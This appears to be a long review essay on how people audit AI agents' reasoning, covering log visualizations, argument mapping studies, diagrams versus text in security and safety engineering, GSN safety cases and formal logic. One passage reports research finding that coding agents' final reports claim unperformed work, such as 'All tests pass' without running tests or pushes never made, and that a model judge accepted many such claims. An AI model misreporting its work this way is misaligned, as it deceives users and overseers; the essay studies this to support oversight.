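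The kind of error probably matters too. A crashed command leaves a record, and colouring it red makes it easy to find. A display that highlights failed actions would not have caught the aquarium error, because every action succeeded and the agent then estimated a number. Many serious errors in code also leave no failed action to highlight. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 500 changes to software that altered its documented behaviour while every existing test still passed. One example is a program that scores answers by similarity of meaning when the specification called for an exact match.

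VibeTrace's success is compatible with the failure of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface. Visualizing a log can help people answer a specific question about recorded events, but a better overview may not help them find errors that the agent itself didn't detect.

### When the summary is wrong

Visual summaries encourage people to read the overview first and open the details only where something looks interesting, as all four experts in the ReTrace pilot did. People are therefore least likely to catch a summary error that shows a failure as a success, because it gives them no reason to look further. When a summary shows a problem that isn't there, they open the details and discover the mistake.

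Agents write such summaries about their own work, usually as a final message to the user. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The low coverage is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The share of actions left out also gave little warning of trouble, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

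Claims with no support in the log are more worrying. In one report, the agent claimed "All tests pass", but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, it claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, and in a third, to have opened a request to merge its code, but neither log contained the command to do so. All three claims describe how the task should have ended, so a reader who knows the plan will find them plausible.

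Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each report by taking the share of it that appeared in order in the plan and subtracting the share that appeared in order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run, but actually reads, writes and reads again. If it reports that it wrote and ran, the whole report matches the plan but only half matches the log, so the score is 0.5.

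The score rose as agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), but some of that rise follows from the method. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the score can't be above zero. The correlation therefore overstates how strongly agents reshape their reports to fit the plan, although the three claims that appear false show what such a report would look like.

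Having another model check the report is not a safe remedy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 of the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and found no supporting action for 63. Their model judge accepted 37 of those 63. An interface that put a green tick on every claim this judge accepted would tick more than half of these unsupported claims.

A safer approach is to build the overview from the log itself, as Sun and colleagues do with fixed rules and no language model. Their graph groups related actions, and every item keeps its original text and its place in the log. When eight AI models acted as monitors, the graph usually made them better at identifying decisions that a user should check and at finding the evidence for those decisions. Those results are for AI monitors, so they don't show that people would catch more errors with the graph.

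Someone reading a graph of the log would still have to judge whether the agent's actions support its claims about the outcome. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any such claim that no logged action could have verified. If the agent claims "All tests pass", for example, the software would only have to look for a test run in the log.

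## What research on argument mapping shows

Logic teachers were drawing diagrams of arguments in the nineteenth century, but large maps were tedious to draw by hand, and the method spread only when software made it quick. Most studies are of university students who map arguments by human authors to improve their critical thinking. Graphionale, a recent exception, maps a model's arguments.

In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), van Gelder, who helped develop mapping-based courses, argues for the method on the grounds that reasoning is complex and visualisation helps people cope with complexity. Davies and colleagues add that a map lets students evaluate an argument one step at a time.

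Argument mapping might help people in three ways. Taking a course in making maps might improve their thinking in general. Reading a map might help them remember or understand an argument. It might also help them find what is wrong with the argument. Auditors need this third benefit, which has by far the least evidence behind it.

### What mapping courses achieve

Van Gelder pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester mapping course. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 76th percentile of the original scores. In the 15 courses with the most mapping practice, the average gain was 0.85 standard deviations.

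Some of that gain would have happened anyway. Van Gelder cites an estimate that students improve by about 0.11 in any semester at university, and another that critical thinking courses of all kinds produce gains of about 0.34. Subtracting the second figure gives mapping an advantage of about 0.36 over other courses. But this comparison is only fair if the mapping courses had similar students, tests and teaching hours, and van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

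Measured gains depend heavily on the choice of test. Most earlier research used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) criticises as unreliable. The paper cites studies in which students took both this test and the logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions.

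Cullen and colleagues therefore used the LSAT questions in their own study. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The control group was 56 other first-years, recruited mainly from students who had been interested in the seminar but did not get a place. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the term than at the start, while control students answered 0.5 more. Seminar students started with lower scores, and adjusting for this reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

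The published effect size of 0.71 is the seminar's advantage over the control group divided by the spread in students' gains. Van Gelder divides gains by the spread in test scores, so the 0.71 isn't directly comparable to his average, even though the two numbers are almost identical. By his measure, the seminar's advantage was about 0.5, or just under 0.4 after the adjustment.

That is still a substantial improvement, but the seminar gave students much more than maps. They spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and three hours in class, roughly 100 hours over the term. Three instructors helped each class of 15 and gave individual feedback every week. The control students had no training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show how much of the improvement came from the maps.

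The lack of random assignment adds a second problem. Students who apply for a demanding seminar and get in may be more motivated than other students, and motivated students may improve more whatever they are taught. Recruiting control students who had also shown interest reduces this difference but may not remove it. Random assignment would have made the two groups more alike at the start, but it would not have solved the first problem.

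### When other students get the same teaching

A better test of the maps themselves is to compare them with another way of teaching the same material. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) describes a 2009 experiment by Butchart and colleagues that came close to this. Students who did mapping exercises with automatic feedback improved by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for those who did them without feedback and 0.19 for those in a standard critical thinking course. The feedback showed only whether students had labelled a claim correctly. These figures suggest that the feedback mattered more than the maps, but Butchart and colleagues did not assign students at random or test the differences between the groups statistically.

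Dwyer then ran a trial with first-year psychology students in Galway, Ireland. One group learned critical thinking through argument maps and another through outlines, which arrange the same claims as indented text. A control group took neither course. Both courses had 12 hours of teaching over six weeks, with the same recorded commentary, and differed only in whether the slides and exercises used maps or outlines.

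Of the 134 students who started, 81 finished. The three groups did not differ reliably in overall critical thinking at the end. Both taught groups did better than the control group on inductive reasoning. The outlining group also did better than the control group on analysis, which includes picking out the parts of an argument. The mapping group's advantage over the control group on analysis fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Mapping and outlining did not differ significantly.

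Evaluation, the skill in the trial closest to auditing, involves judging whether an argument's claims are credible and relevant and whether they support its conclusion. It took up half the teaching time, but the three groups did not differ reliably on it (p = 0.10). Dwyer found an advantage over the control group only when he combined the two taught groups. The published account of the trial, *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), reports that the mapping group did better than the control group on evaluation, but in the thesis the mapping group by itself had an advantage only on inductive reasoning.

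The trial was too small to show that maps and outlines are equally good. Dwyer calculated that he needed about 40 students per group but ended up with an average of 27, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference. Losing 40% of the students also makes the groups harder to compare, because those who dropped out of a mapping course may differ from those who dropped out of an outlining course. The 12 hours is also about an eighth of the time the Princeton students spent.

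*An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) reports a later trial that again used the weaker comparison, with 74 students taking either an online mapping course or no course. The mapping students did better overall and on argument analysis, but an outlining course might have achieved the same.

An experiment with Belvedere, a program for recording scientific arguments, also compared formats directly. In *A critical review of argument visualization tools*, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues consider it one of the few sound experiments in the field because it assigned students to formats at random. Sixty students worked in pairs on an unsolved scientific problem and recorded the evidence as a graph, a table or plain text. Afterwards they took a multiple-choice test and wrote an essay. No difference between formats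 was significant. The students with tables scored highest and those with text lowest, but 20 students per format are too few to establish that order.

### Reading a map instead of a text

Students in these courses made their own maps, but an auditor usually receives a finished one. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (2010), Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart tested the effect of reading maps without making them. They gave 400 students ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, presented as text, a black-and-white map or a colour map. Each format had a 30-claim and a 50-claim version.

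After handing back the material, the students took a recall test. They read statements from the argument, each followed by "because" or "but", and had to fill in the reason or objection. They then took a comprehension test, in which they had to say whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the idea that computers can think.

*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) repeated the experiment with 131 students, some in a lecture hall and some alone in a booth. The table gives the average scores for text and colour maps.

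| Experiment | Recall with text (of 28) | Recall with map | Comprehension with text (of 12) | Comprehension with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, 30 claims | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 2010, 50 claims | 2.8 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 2013, 30 claims, lecture hall | 5.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| 2013, 30 claims, alone | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Maps improved recall in both experiments. Black-and-white maps worked about as well as colour ones, so the gain did not come mainly from colour. Part of it may have come from the form of the test. Links in an argument map carry labels such as "because" and "but", so students with maps had seen the claims laid out much as the test presented them.

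Maps had no reliable effect on comprehension, and in three of the four rows the students with maps scored slightly lower. The test was a poor measure, because students could get six answers right by guessing and averaged only about seven. Students also had to give back the map before the test, so they had to remember how a claim led to the conclusion or work it out again, instead of tracing it on the map. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a map helps people understand an argument while they can see the map.

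The benefit for recall was also short-lived. Dwyer and colleagues had another 286 students study an argument that aggression has biological causes. Immediately afterwards, students with maps recalled more, but among the 199 who came back a week later, those with maps no longer did reliably better. Neither this experiment nor the one from 2010 confirmed the search theory's prediction that maps help more with longer arguments. The advantage of colour maps in 2010 was larger with 50 claims than with 30, and the advantage of maps in the aggression experiment was smaller for the longer argument, but neither difference was reliable.

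In a third experiment, 136 students worked with a text about American gun rights by filling in 12 blank boxes in a map, filling in 12 blank lines in an outline, or writing a summary. Their average recall scores out of 24 were 9.4 for maps, 7.8 for outlines and 4.8 for summaries. Dwyer and colleagues found no significant difference between maps and outlines, and suggest that arranging the claims in a hierarchy matters more than drawing them. The evidence for this is not strong, since a simple comparison of the map and outline averages gives p ≈ 0.03 and a modest advantage for maps remains possible.

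All these students were new to argument maps and had only heard a lecture about them. Dwyer and colleagues think the students may have needed more training to benefit fully. In *Effectiveness of computer-assisted argument mapping for comprehension, recall, and retention*, Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama (2018) trained 120 Iranian students of English for 12 sessions before testing them. Those who worked on a computer did better on recall and comprehension than those who worked on paper. But every student used maps, so the study can't show whether trained readers do better with a map than with text.

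### Does a map help people find the flaw?

Few studies have directly tested whether people find errors more reliably in argument maps than in prose. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education, sorts them by what they measured. Fifteen used achievement tests, nine had students reproduce maps, seven used essays, and the others mostly combined several measures. The review has no category for finding errors in an argument. Some of the achievement tests include questions about weak arguments, but a total score doesn't show how students did on those questions.

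The review also shows that research quality has improved little since the early courses. Thirty-four of the 45 studies were quasi-experiments, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Some recent work still lacks a control group. Crudele and Raffaghelli's *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, for example, tested one group of Italian students three times over four days, so the students' improvement could have come from practice with the tests.

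A reader may understand which premises support an argument's conclusion and still miss a flaw, such as a premise that uses a word in two senses. In *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies*, Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) treat recognising structure and recognising fallacies as separate skills and built a test of both. *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023) reports that graphs had a positive effect on how 25 participants interpreted texts, but it did not test whether they could find flaws.

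The Princeton study comes somewhat closer, because some LSAT questions ask for the flaw in a short argument and the seminar students improved on the test as a whole. But they answered from ordinary text, so the result reflects what they learned in the seminar, not the effect of reading a map. Their essays also showed a better understanding of the assigned arguments than essays from a large lecture course, though the comparison included only 15 seminar essays.

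In 2018, Cullen and colleagues were running laboratory experiments to separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of the teaching. Beginners would learn to analyse arguments from either diagrams or prose, then answer questions about new texts accompanied by either a diagram or a matching verbal description. This would show whether a diagram of an argument's structure helps more than a description of it. But the questions were about the structure of the arguments, so the experiments would not show whether diagrams help people find errors.

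### Structured arguments in intelligence analysis

The most direct test comes from intelligence analysis, where developers have offered software to help analysts set out their reasoning. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004) tested one common format, which is named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and has six parts. In his example, the claim is that Harry is a British citizen, and the grounds are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the rule that people born there are generally British, and the backing is the law behind that rule. A rebuttal gives exceptions, such as having foreign parents, and a qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the claim is.

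The participants were 22 employees of a research company who belonged to its intelligence-analysis network. Each read an article arguing either that better health care in America could also be cheaper or that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. The researchers had edited both articles to look reasonable but contain serious gaps. In particular, neither dealt with obvious objections. Participants rated how sound the argument was, worked through a short tutorial, filled in a Toulmin template for the article and then rated the argument again.

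After filling in the template, people rated the health article 0.6 points less sound on a five-point scale. Ratings of the Saudi article hardly changed. The drop is significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one (p ≈ 0.09). The researchers had written the Saudi article to follow Toulmin's format closely, so the template may have helped only where the structure was hard to see. With 12 readers for one article and 10 for the other, the difference between the articles could also be chance.

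Even a clear drop would be hard to interpret. No group read the article a second time without the template. People spent an average of 44 minutes on the template and the second rating, about twice as long as on the article itself, and they might have become just as critical by rereading it. Both articles were flawed and nobody had to name a flaw, so we can't tell whether people's judgement improved or they just became more suspicious in general.

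The ten people who filled in templates for the Saudi article broke the same text into anywhere from 10 to 39 elements, and the number of pieces of evidence they found for the claim ranged from 1 to 22. The article contained no rebuttals, but nine of the ten templates listed at least one. People had either supplied their own objections or put something else in the rebuttal box. If they supplied their own, the template had made them think about what was missing, as an auditor should, but anyone who then read only the template would think that the article had dealt with objections.

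Cheikes and colleagues also tested how people read structures made by someone else. Twenty participants received another person's template for the article they had not read, rated the argument and then read the article. They spent about 10 minutes on the template and 28 on the article. But the results only partly supported the researchers' predictions that the templates would represent the articles accurately and be easy to understand.

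### Reading a map that a machine has drawn

When students make a map, they have to decide which premises belong together, what each one supports and what the author has left unstated. Van Gelder notes that this can be surprisingly hard even for philosophers. The instructors at Princeton rarely explained the texts, because they wanted students to work out the arguments for themselves. A machine-drawn map saves time by removing most of this work, but the work may be what improved the students' reasoning.

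Consistent with this, people in the intelligence study who found their template harder to complete changed their ratings more (a correlation of 0.42). The effort may have made them look more closely at the argument, or the weaknesses they noticed may have made the template harder to fill in.

The gains from mapping courses are therefore weak evidence of how well an auditor will do with a finished map. They are better evidence that such courses could help train auditors, since the Princeton students improved on questions that came without maps. But an outlining course might work just as well, and regular feedback may matter more than either format.

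The reading experiments are closer to an auditor's situation, but the clearest benefit they found was better recall, which an auditor hardly needs when the map is on the screen. Better recall could still help with a long trace, where the reader has to connect claims that don't fit in one view. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues have their own limits, but they remain better evidence about finding errors in machine-drawn graphs than anything in the literature on argument mapping.

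That literature gives auditors two reasons for caution. Ten people drew ten very different structures from one article, so a machine's map is only one possible reading of a text. The auditor can't see from the map where another reading would differ. Readers may also rely heavily on how a map looks. *Show me your opinion* (2016) found that people interpreted argument diagrams best when they had both the text and the graphic cues, but the graphic cues alone seemed very important. If a converter gives a weak argument the same tidy layout as a strong one, some readers may judge it by the layout.

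An interface could leave some of the work to the auditor by hiding the links to an important claim until the auditor has said what that claim depends on. None of these studies tested this design. In the clinic's fuel calculation, the auditor would have to decide whether the 12-hour running time depends on the 60 litres in the tank or the 40 litres left for the fridge, which is the choice the model got wrong.

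## Diagrams against text in software, security and safety work

Researchers who compared diagrams with text or tables in software, security and safety work found no consistent advantage for diagrams, though few of them tested whether people find errors. If diagrams make flawed reasoning easier to catch, the benefit should show up in these fields. Engineers have long used diagrams to set out complex reasoning about their systems, and a flaw they miss can injure people or expose their data. They also learn to read these diagrams in their training, whereas the students in the map-reading experiments were new to argument maps.

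### Security risks in tables and graphs

The clearest result favours tables over graphs. Labunets and colleagues compared a graph and a table of an IT system's security risks. Each linked threats to the weaknesses they exploit, the assets they harm and the controls that would stop them. The graph used CORAS, a notation that draws these items as icons joined by arrows. The table, adapted from an American government standard, gave one attack per row. Designers of CORAS helped check that both formats had the same content.

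In the first study, 69 students in Italy and Brazil each used one format. In the second, 83 people, about half of them on a professional cybersecurity course, used a table for one system and a graph for another. They had about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets an incident could harm. Precision is the share of listed items that were correct, and recall is the share of correct items that were listed. The last two rows show a single score that combines both.

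| | Table, study 1 | Graph, study 1 | Table, study 2 | Graph, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86% | 80% | 92% | 82% |
| Recall | 89% | 73% | 88% | 68% |
| Simple questions | 94% | 80% | 93% | 76% |
| Complex questions | 82% | 73% | 89% | 73% |

Graphs mainly made people miss information. Labunets and colleagues estimate that readers of the graph got about one more answer wrong out of every ten they gave, but left out about one more of every five key items. The difference in recall, the share of key items reported, was large in both studies, at 0.98 and 1.35 standard deviations.

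Graphs also trailed tables on complex questions, where cognitive fit theory suggests they should do best because those questions involve more relationships. In the second study, 80% of people using tables reached the overall median for recall on complex questions, compared with 23% of people using graphs. The gap between the combined scores narrowed from 14 points on simple questions to 9 on complex ones in the first study. In the second, it narrowed only from 17 to 16, though only two of the 12 questions counted as simple.

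Labunets and colleagues had developed a graphical method of their own and expected the graph to do better. They attribute the result to how people search. Suppose a question asks for the worst harm a cyber criminal could do to the confidentiality of data. In the table, the reader finds each row that names the cyber criminal and reads across. In the graph, the cyber criminal appears only once, but the reader has to follow every path from it and may stop after the first. This would explain why graphs reduced recall more than precision.

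They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. They propose asking increasingly hard questions until looking up rows no longer works. The graph should then work better, unless it has become too large to read. No question in the second study involved more than two relationships, and a long reasoning trace can have far longer chains.

The experiment may have favoured the table in other ways. The questions used the names of item types, such as assets. These names were also the table's column headings, but the graph showed the types as icons. People could also filter the table in a spreadsheet, while the graph came as a PDF.

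Participants did not have to find mistakes in either format, but auditors do need to find information reliably. A reader who doubts one figure in a trace must then find every conclusion that depends on it, and these results suggest that people may miss more of these conclusions in a graph. A table could list each step beside the earlier steps it uses, but Zhou and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues did not test such a table on model reasoning.

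### Finding errors and hazards

Finding hazards is similar to looking for what an argument has left out, which is part of an audit. Labunets and colleagues review several experiments on hazard finding by Stålhane and Sindre. In the first, written descriptions of how people use a system helped participants find more threats involving the computer system, and more in a category called "wrong patient", than diagrams of the same uses did. In later experiments, text was better for finding threats from a system's functions or its users' behaviour. Sequence diagrams, which show the messages that parts of a system exchange, were better for finding threats from its internal workings.

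Stålhane and Sindre concluded that information must stay in the analyst's focus, not merely be included. By the same logic, a reasoning graph might help an auditor notice a bad link between two steps but distract them from a misreading of the original question.

Text also did better in an experiment on software tests. In *Comparing Three Notations for Defining Scenario-based Model Tests*, Hoisl, Sobernig and Strembeck showed 20 software professionals test scenarios as sequence diagrams, as code, and as structured sentences beginning with "Given", "When" and "Then". In each of six tasks, participants answered five questions about whether a test would pass or fail if the software model changed. They preferred the sentences, and were faster and more accurate with them than with the diagrams or code.

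Scale may be part of the reason. Hoisl and colleagues' introductory example takes four lines in sentences and 17 in code, and its sequence diagram needs several nested boxes. According to Labunets and colleagues, the researchers thought that the diagrams became hard to understand in complex scenarios and that the code required special preparation.

The most direct evidence that diagrams help people find errors comes from *An Experimental Scrutiny of Visual Design Modelling*, which reports four runs of an experiment with 43 participants in total. The experiment compared a graphical design language called VCL with UML and OCL. UML is a standard set of software diagrams, and OCL is a formal text language for rules that the diagrams can't express. The results suggest that VCL helped people find defects and understand designs. But UML is already graphical, so the experiment didn't compare diagrams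 with prose. It may show only that rules are easier to check when they are drawn than when they are written in formal text.

Diagrams can also help when added to text. Labunets and colleagues describe five experiments by Abrahão and colleagues, with 112 participants in total, in which people understood software requirements significantly better when they had sequence diagrams as well as the written specification. A reasoning graph shown beside its source text might help in the same way, though it also gives people more to read.

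de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, compared diagrams directly with the text of safety standards. Sixteen students had to identify what the standards required, and their average score was 17% higher with diagrams. The difference could be chance (p = 0.096), and seven of the 16 disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. Text seemed to work better for showing when a requirement applied, so de la Vara and colleagues suggest combining diagrams with tables.

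### Training and preference

People need training to read some diagrams but may need none to read the equivalent text. In an experiment by Ottensooser and colleagues that Labunets and colleagues summarise, all participants understood written descriptions of business processes well. The only participants who understood the diagrams well were students who already knew the notation. Training does not always remove the difference, however. In Labunets and colleagues' own experiments, self-rated knowledge of security and modelling had no reliable effect on the table's lead over the diagram.

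Experience may also affect which format people rely on. Heijstek (2012), in *Architecture design in global and model-centric software development*, filmed 47 people, including 12 professional developers, as they answered questions about four software designs. Each design had a page of text and a page with a diagram, side by side, with one always more detailed than the other. People answered an average of 7.70 out of 12 questions correctly when the text was more detailed and 7.35 when the diagram was, a difference that could be due to chance. More detailed diagrams gave no general advantage, even on questions about how the parts of a system connect.

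The recordings of which page people looked at showed that 62% relied mainly on diagrams. These people answered faster and rated diagrams as more effective, but those who relied mainly on text gave more correct answers and tended to be more experienced. The difference was still about 1.2 questions after adjusting for experience, self-rated modelling skill and native language. Reading text may not have caused the higher scores, since giving people more detailed text made no reliable difference. Careful readers may simply choose text more often.

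Nine of the 47 participants answered at least one question after looking only at the page without the answer, although the other page was on the same desk. Auditors may likewise not consult the source text even when they have it.

Even when people looked at both pages, many trusted the diagram more. In Heijstek's practice question, the text and the diagram contradicted each other, and only 35% of the people who looked at both gave the answer in the text. Many said they had noticed the contradiction and deliberately chosen the diagram. This is only one question, but it is a bad sign for converted graphs, because an auditor should trust the source text when the converter makes a mistake.

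Preference was a poor guide to performance in other experiments too. Labunets and colleagues report that people in a study by Sharafi and colleagues preferred diagrams of software requirements to text, although they answered questions just as accurately with text and took considerably less time. In two earlier studies by Labunets's team, participants thought visual methods of risk assessment were more effective than textual ones, although the two kinds produced similar results.

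Labunets and colleagues say that people rated tables and graphs equally in their newer experiments, but the evidence for this is unreliable. In both studies, the published averages and spreads for the first eight questionnaire questions are identical for the two formats to two decimal places, almost certainly because of a copying error.

Diagrams may still be useful for group work. In an article on the software modelling website Modeling Languages, Jolak reports that people using graphical designs had more active discussions than people using text. An audit team might benefit from that even if diagrams did not help its members find more errors when working alone.

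### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

In some industries, anyone who builds a dangerous system has to argue in writing that it is safe enough to use. The argument and its evidence make up a safety case. According to *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017), safety cases were developed in Britain between the 1950s and the 1980s in response to several incidents, including a fire at a nuclear reactor. A safety case resembles a reasoning graph much more than a table of risks does, because its claims rest on other claims and a reviewer has to decide whether to accept the conclusion.

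Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. A goal is a claim, a strategy is a way of breaking a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is the evidence for a goal. Context supplies definitions and background. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, gives the example of a control system with three known hazards. A simplified version looks like this:

```
Goal: the control system is acceptably safe
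├── Goal: all identified hazards are eliminated or sufficiently reduced
│   ├── Context: the hazard analysis identified H1, H2 and H3
│   └── Strategy: argue over each hazard in turn
│       ├── Goal: H1 has been eliminated
│       │   └── Solution: formal verification
│       ├── Goal: the yearly chance of H2 is below 1 in 1,000,000
│       │   └── Solution: fault tree analysis
│       └── Goal: the yearly chance of H3 is below 1 in 1,000
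│           └── Solution: fault tree analysis
└── Goal: the software was developed to the required standard
    └── Solution: records of the development process
```

The fault tree analyses work out how failures could combine to cause a hazard, and a reviewer who doubts one of them can see from the diagram which goal depends on it. But the diagram would look just as complete if the hazard analysis had missed a fourth hazard. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that most safety arguments, like this one, contain a step from "all identified hazards" to "all hazards". Rewriting the premise as "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument logically valid but only moves the uncertainty into the premise.

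### The case for GSN and the case for text

GSN is meant to help the many readers of a safety case, including designers, operators and regulators, follow and challenge the same argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) presents GSN as a way to make claims, evidence and the links between them explicit. The standard also lists mistakes people can still make in GSN, such as an "essay in the box" or "leaps of faith". *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* (2005) reports that a growing number of European aerospace, railway and defence companies were using GSN.

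Companies may use GSN for reasons other than finding flaws. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* explains that the company, which makes software for safety-critical systems, wrote one version of its argument in GSN because external auditors expected that format. To convince its own safety engineers, the company used a network of probabilities, which let them express doubt and weight parts of the argument differently.

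Holloway argues that some people find words easier to follow than diagrams. He notes that lawyers and philosophers set out complex arguments almost entirely in prose, and that the clearest safety case in an earlier review he worked on was also in prose. He rewrote the control system example in five text formats: ordinary prose, prose with labelled claims, an outline, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and nested code. He predicted that engineers would eventually work mainly in text, with diagrams as an aid.

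Two slips in Holloway's versions show how explicit references can help. In the prose version, all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the first verb should be "eliminated". The sentence reads smoothly, so the slip is easy to miss. In the proof, the line concluding that all the hazards have been dealt with cites the lines about H2 and H3 but not the one about H1. The proof is also text, so a reader can follow its references and see that the line about H1 supports nothing without needing a diagram.

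Heavner and Holloway suggest two further formats, a table and a structured document. The document first lists the claims from the top down, then argues for them from the bottom up, so readers see the support for each claim before that claim is used to support another. They did not test whether either format works better than GSN.

### What a formal safety argument can catch

If engineers wrote safety arguments in formal logic, software could check the steps. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that propose formalising all or part of such arguments. Six claimed or implied that automatic checks would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even showed that real safety arguments often contain mistakes that these checks could catch.

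Software can detect formal fallacies, which are errors in the form of an argument, such as using the conclusion as a premise, but it can't detect errors of meaning. Graydon shows this with a short program that has two premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers. The program derives the conclusion that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Each step follows the rules, but the program can't detect that "bank" has two meanings.

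Graydon also examined the errors that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three real safety arguments. He counted 45 and classed none as strictly formal. Sixteen used the wrong reasons for a claim, ten used misleading language, and five left out key evidence. Formal versions of these arguments could easily contain the same mistakes. For example, an engineer could write a rule that software meets its deadlines if someone has reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests. A proof checker would accept the rule, although neither condition shows that the software is fast enough.

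Rushby, one of the researchers in Graydon's survey, makes the best case for formalisation. He argues that mechanical checks would free experts to concentrate on the parts that need judgement, and he reports that theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own formal proofs. He also called for experiments to test whether the approach helps with safety cases.

Graydon replies that experts can't review the premises separately from the logic. A measurement of how long a program takes may be fine for one purpose but misleading for another, so the reviewer has to see how the argument uses it. Some of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who need to read the argument also can't follow formal logic. If they make more mistakes as a result than the software catches, formalisation could make a system less safe.

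### Do reviewers find more flaws in a diagram?

No experiment appears to have shown that reviewers find more flaws in a safety case drawn in GSN than in the same case written as text. Holloway noted in 2008 that apparently nobody had properly compared the notations, and suggested this was because such an experiment is hard to design. For example, researchers would have to decide whether it is worse for a notation to make people reject a sound argument or accept a flawed one.

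It is also hard to know how many flaws a real safety case contains. Graydon reports that when two people reviewed the same arguments, each missed some fallacies that the other found. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting known errors, as in Zhou and colleagues' maths study, and giving reviewers the same argument in GSN and in prose.

A notation might also affect the argument before any reviewer sees it. People who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument. Even if it does, reviewers would not necessarily catch more flaws. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts more weight on working practice. It warns that engineers who treat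 a safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact, when confirmation bias can shape it, and argues that they can do substantially better without new notations or tools.

Other engineers have changed the notation so that it can show doubts about a claim. BlackBerry QNX added a method to GSN in which the writer supports a claim by ruling out reasons to doubt it, and the 2021 standard includes a way to record challenges to an argument. In the clinic's map, a reviewer might add a challenge beside the 12-hour running time, asking whether that figure leaves out the fuel reserved for the water pump.

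## Experiments on reading formal logic and proofs

Experiments suggest that formal specifications aren't easy for people to interpret, although many researchers expect them to be because they have exact rules of meaning. People often approved rules that allowed the outcome they were supposed to prevent, and translating the rules into English or drawing them as trees made no reliable difference. People preferred proofs drawn as trees to proofs written as text, but didn't measurably understand them better.

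This matters because a proof checker takes the specification for granted, so only a person can judge whether it is the right one.

### What a temporal-logic rule means

Most of the experiments use temporal logic, a family of notations for stating what must hold over time. Suppose the clinic wants a rule for its fridge during the ten-hour power cut. In signal temporal logic (STL), which deals with changing measurements, the rule could be:

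```
G[0,10](temperature < 8)
```

`G` stands for "globally" and means "at every moment", so the temperature must stay below 8 °C from hour 0 to hour 10. If `F`, for "finally", replaced `G`, the temperature would have to be below 8 °C only at some moment in those ten hours, so a fridge that started cold and then failed would satisfy the formula.

The first version also has a gap, because a fridge at −5 °C satisfies it and freezing ruins many vaccines. A reader can understand every symbol and still miss this, because noticing it requires asking what else the rule allows.

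Rules in research papers are longer. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote the following one as a simple case (here with words in place of the logical symbols):

```
(A and B) or (not A and C)

A = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
B = G[473,490](v_y >= 3.31)
C = F[473,491](y < 10.54)
```

If `z` stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then `v_y` must be at least 3.31 throughout times 473 to 490. If `z` reaches 1.69 at any point between times 470 and 491, then `y` must be below 10.54 at least once between times 473 and 491. Each comparison is easy to check, but to know whether the rule guarantees a good outcome, a reader has to consider every sequence of values it permits.

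### Judging whether a rule guarantees a safe win

Siu and colleagues first looked for evidence that people can interpret such rules. They found 25 papers on temporal logic, published between 2012 and 2022, that claimed the rules were interpretable. Three cited relevant social science, but none of the three built it into their methods. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. Graydon found a similar gap in papers on formal safety arguments.

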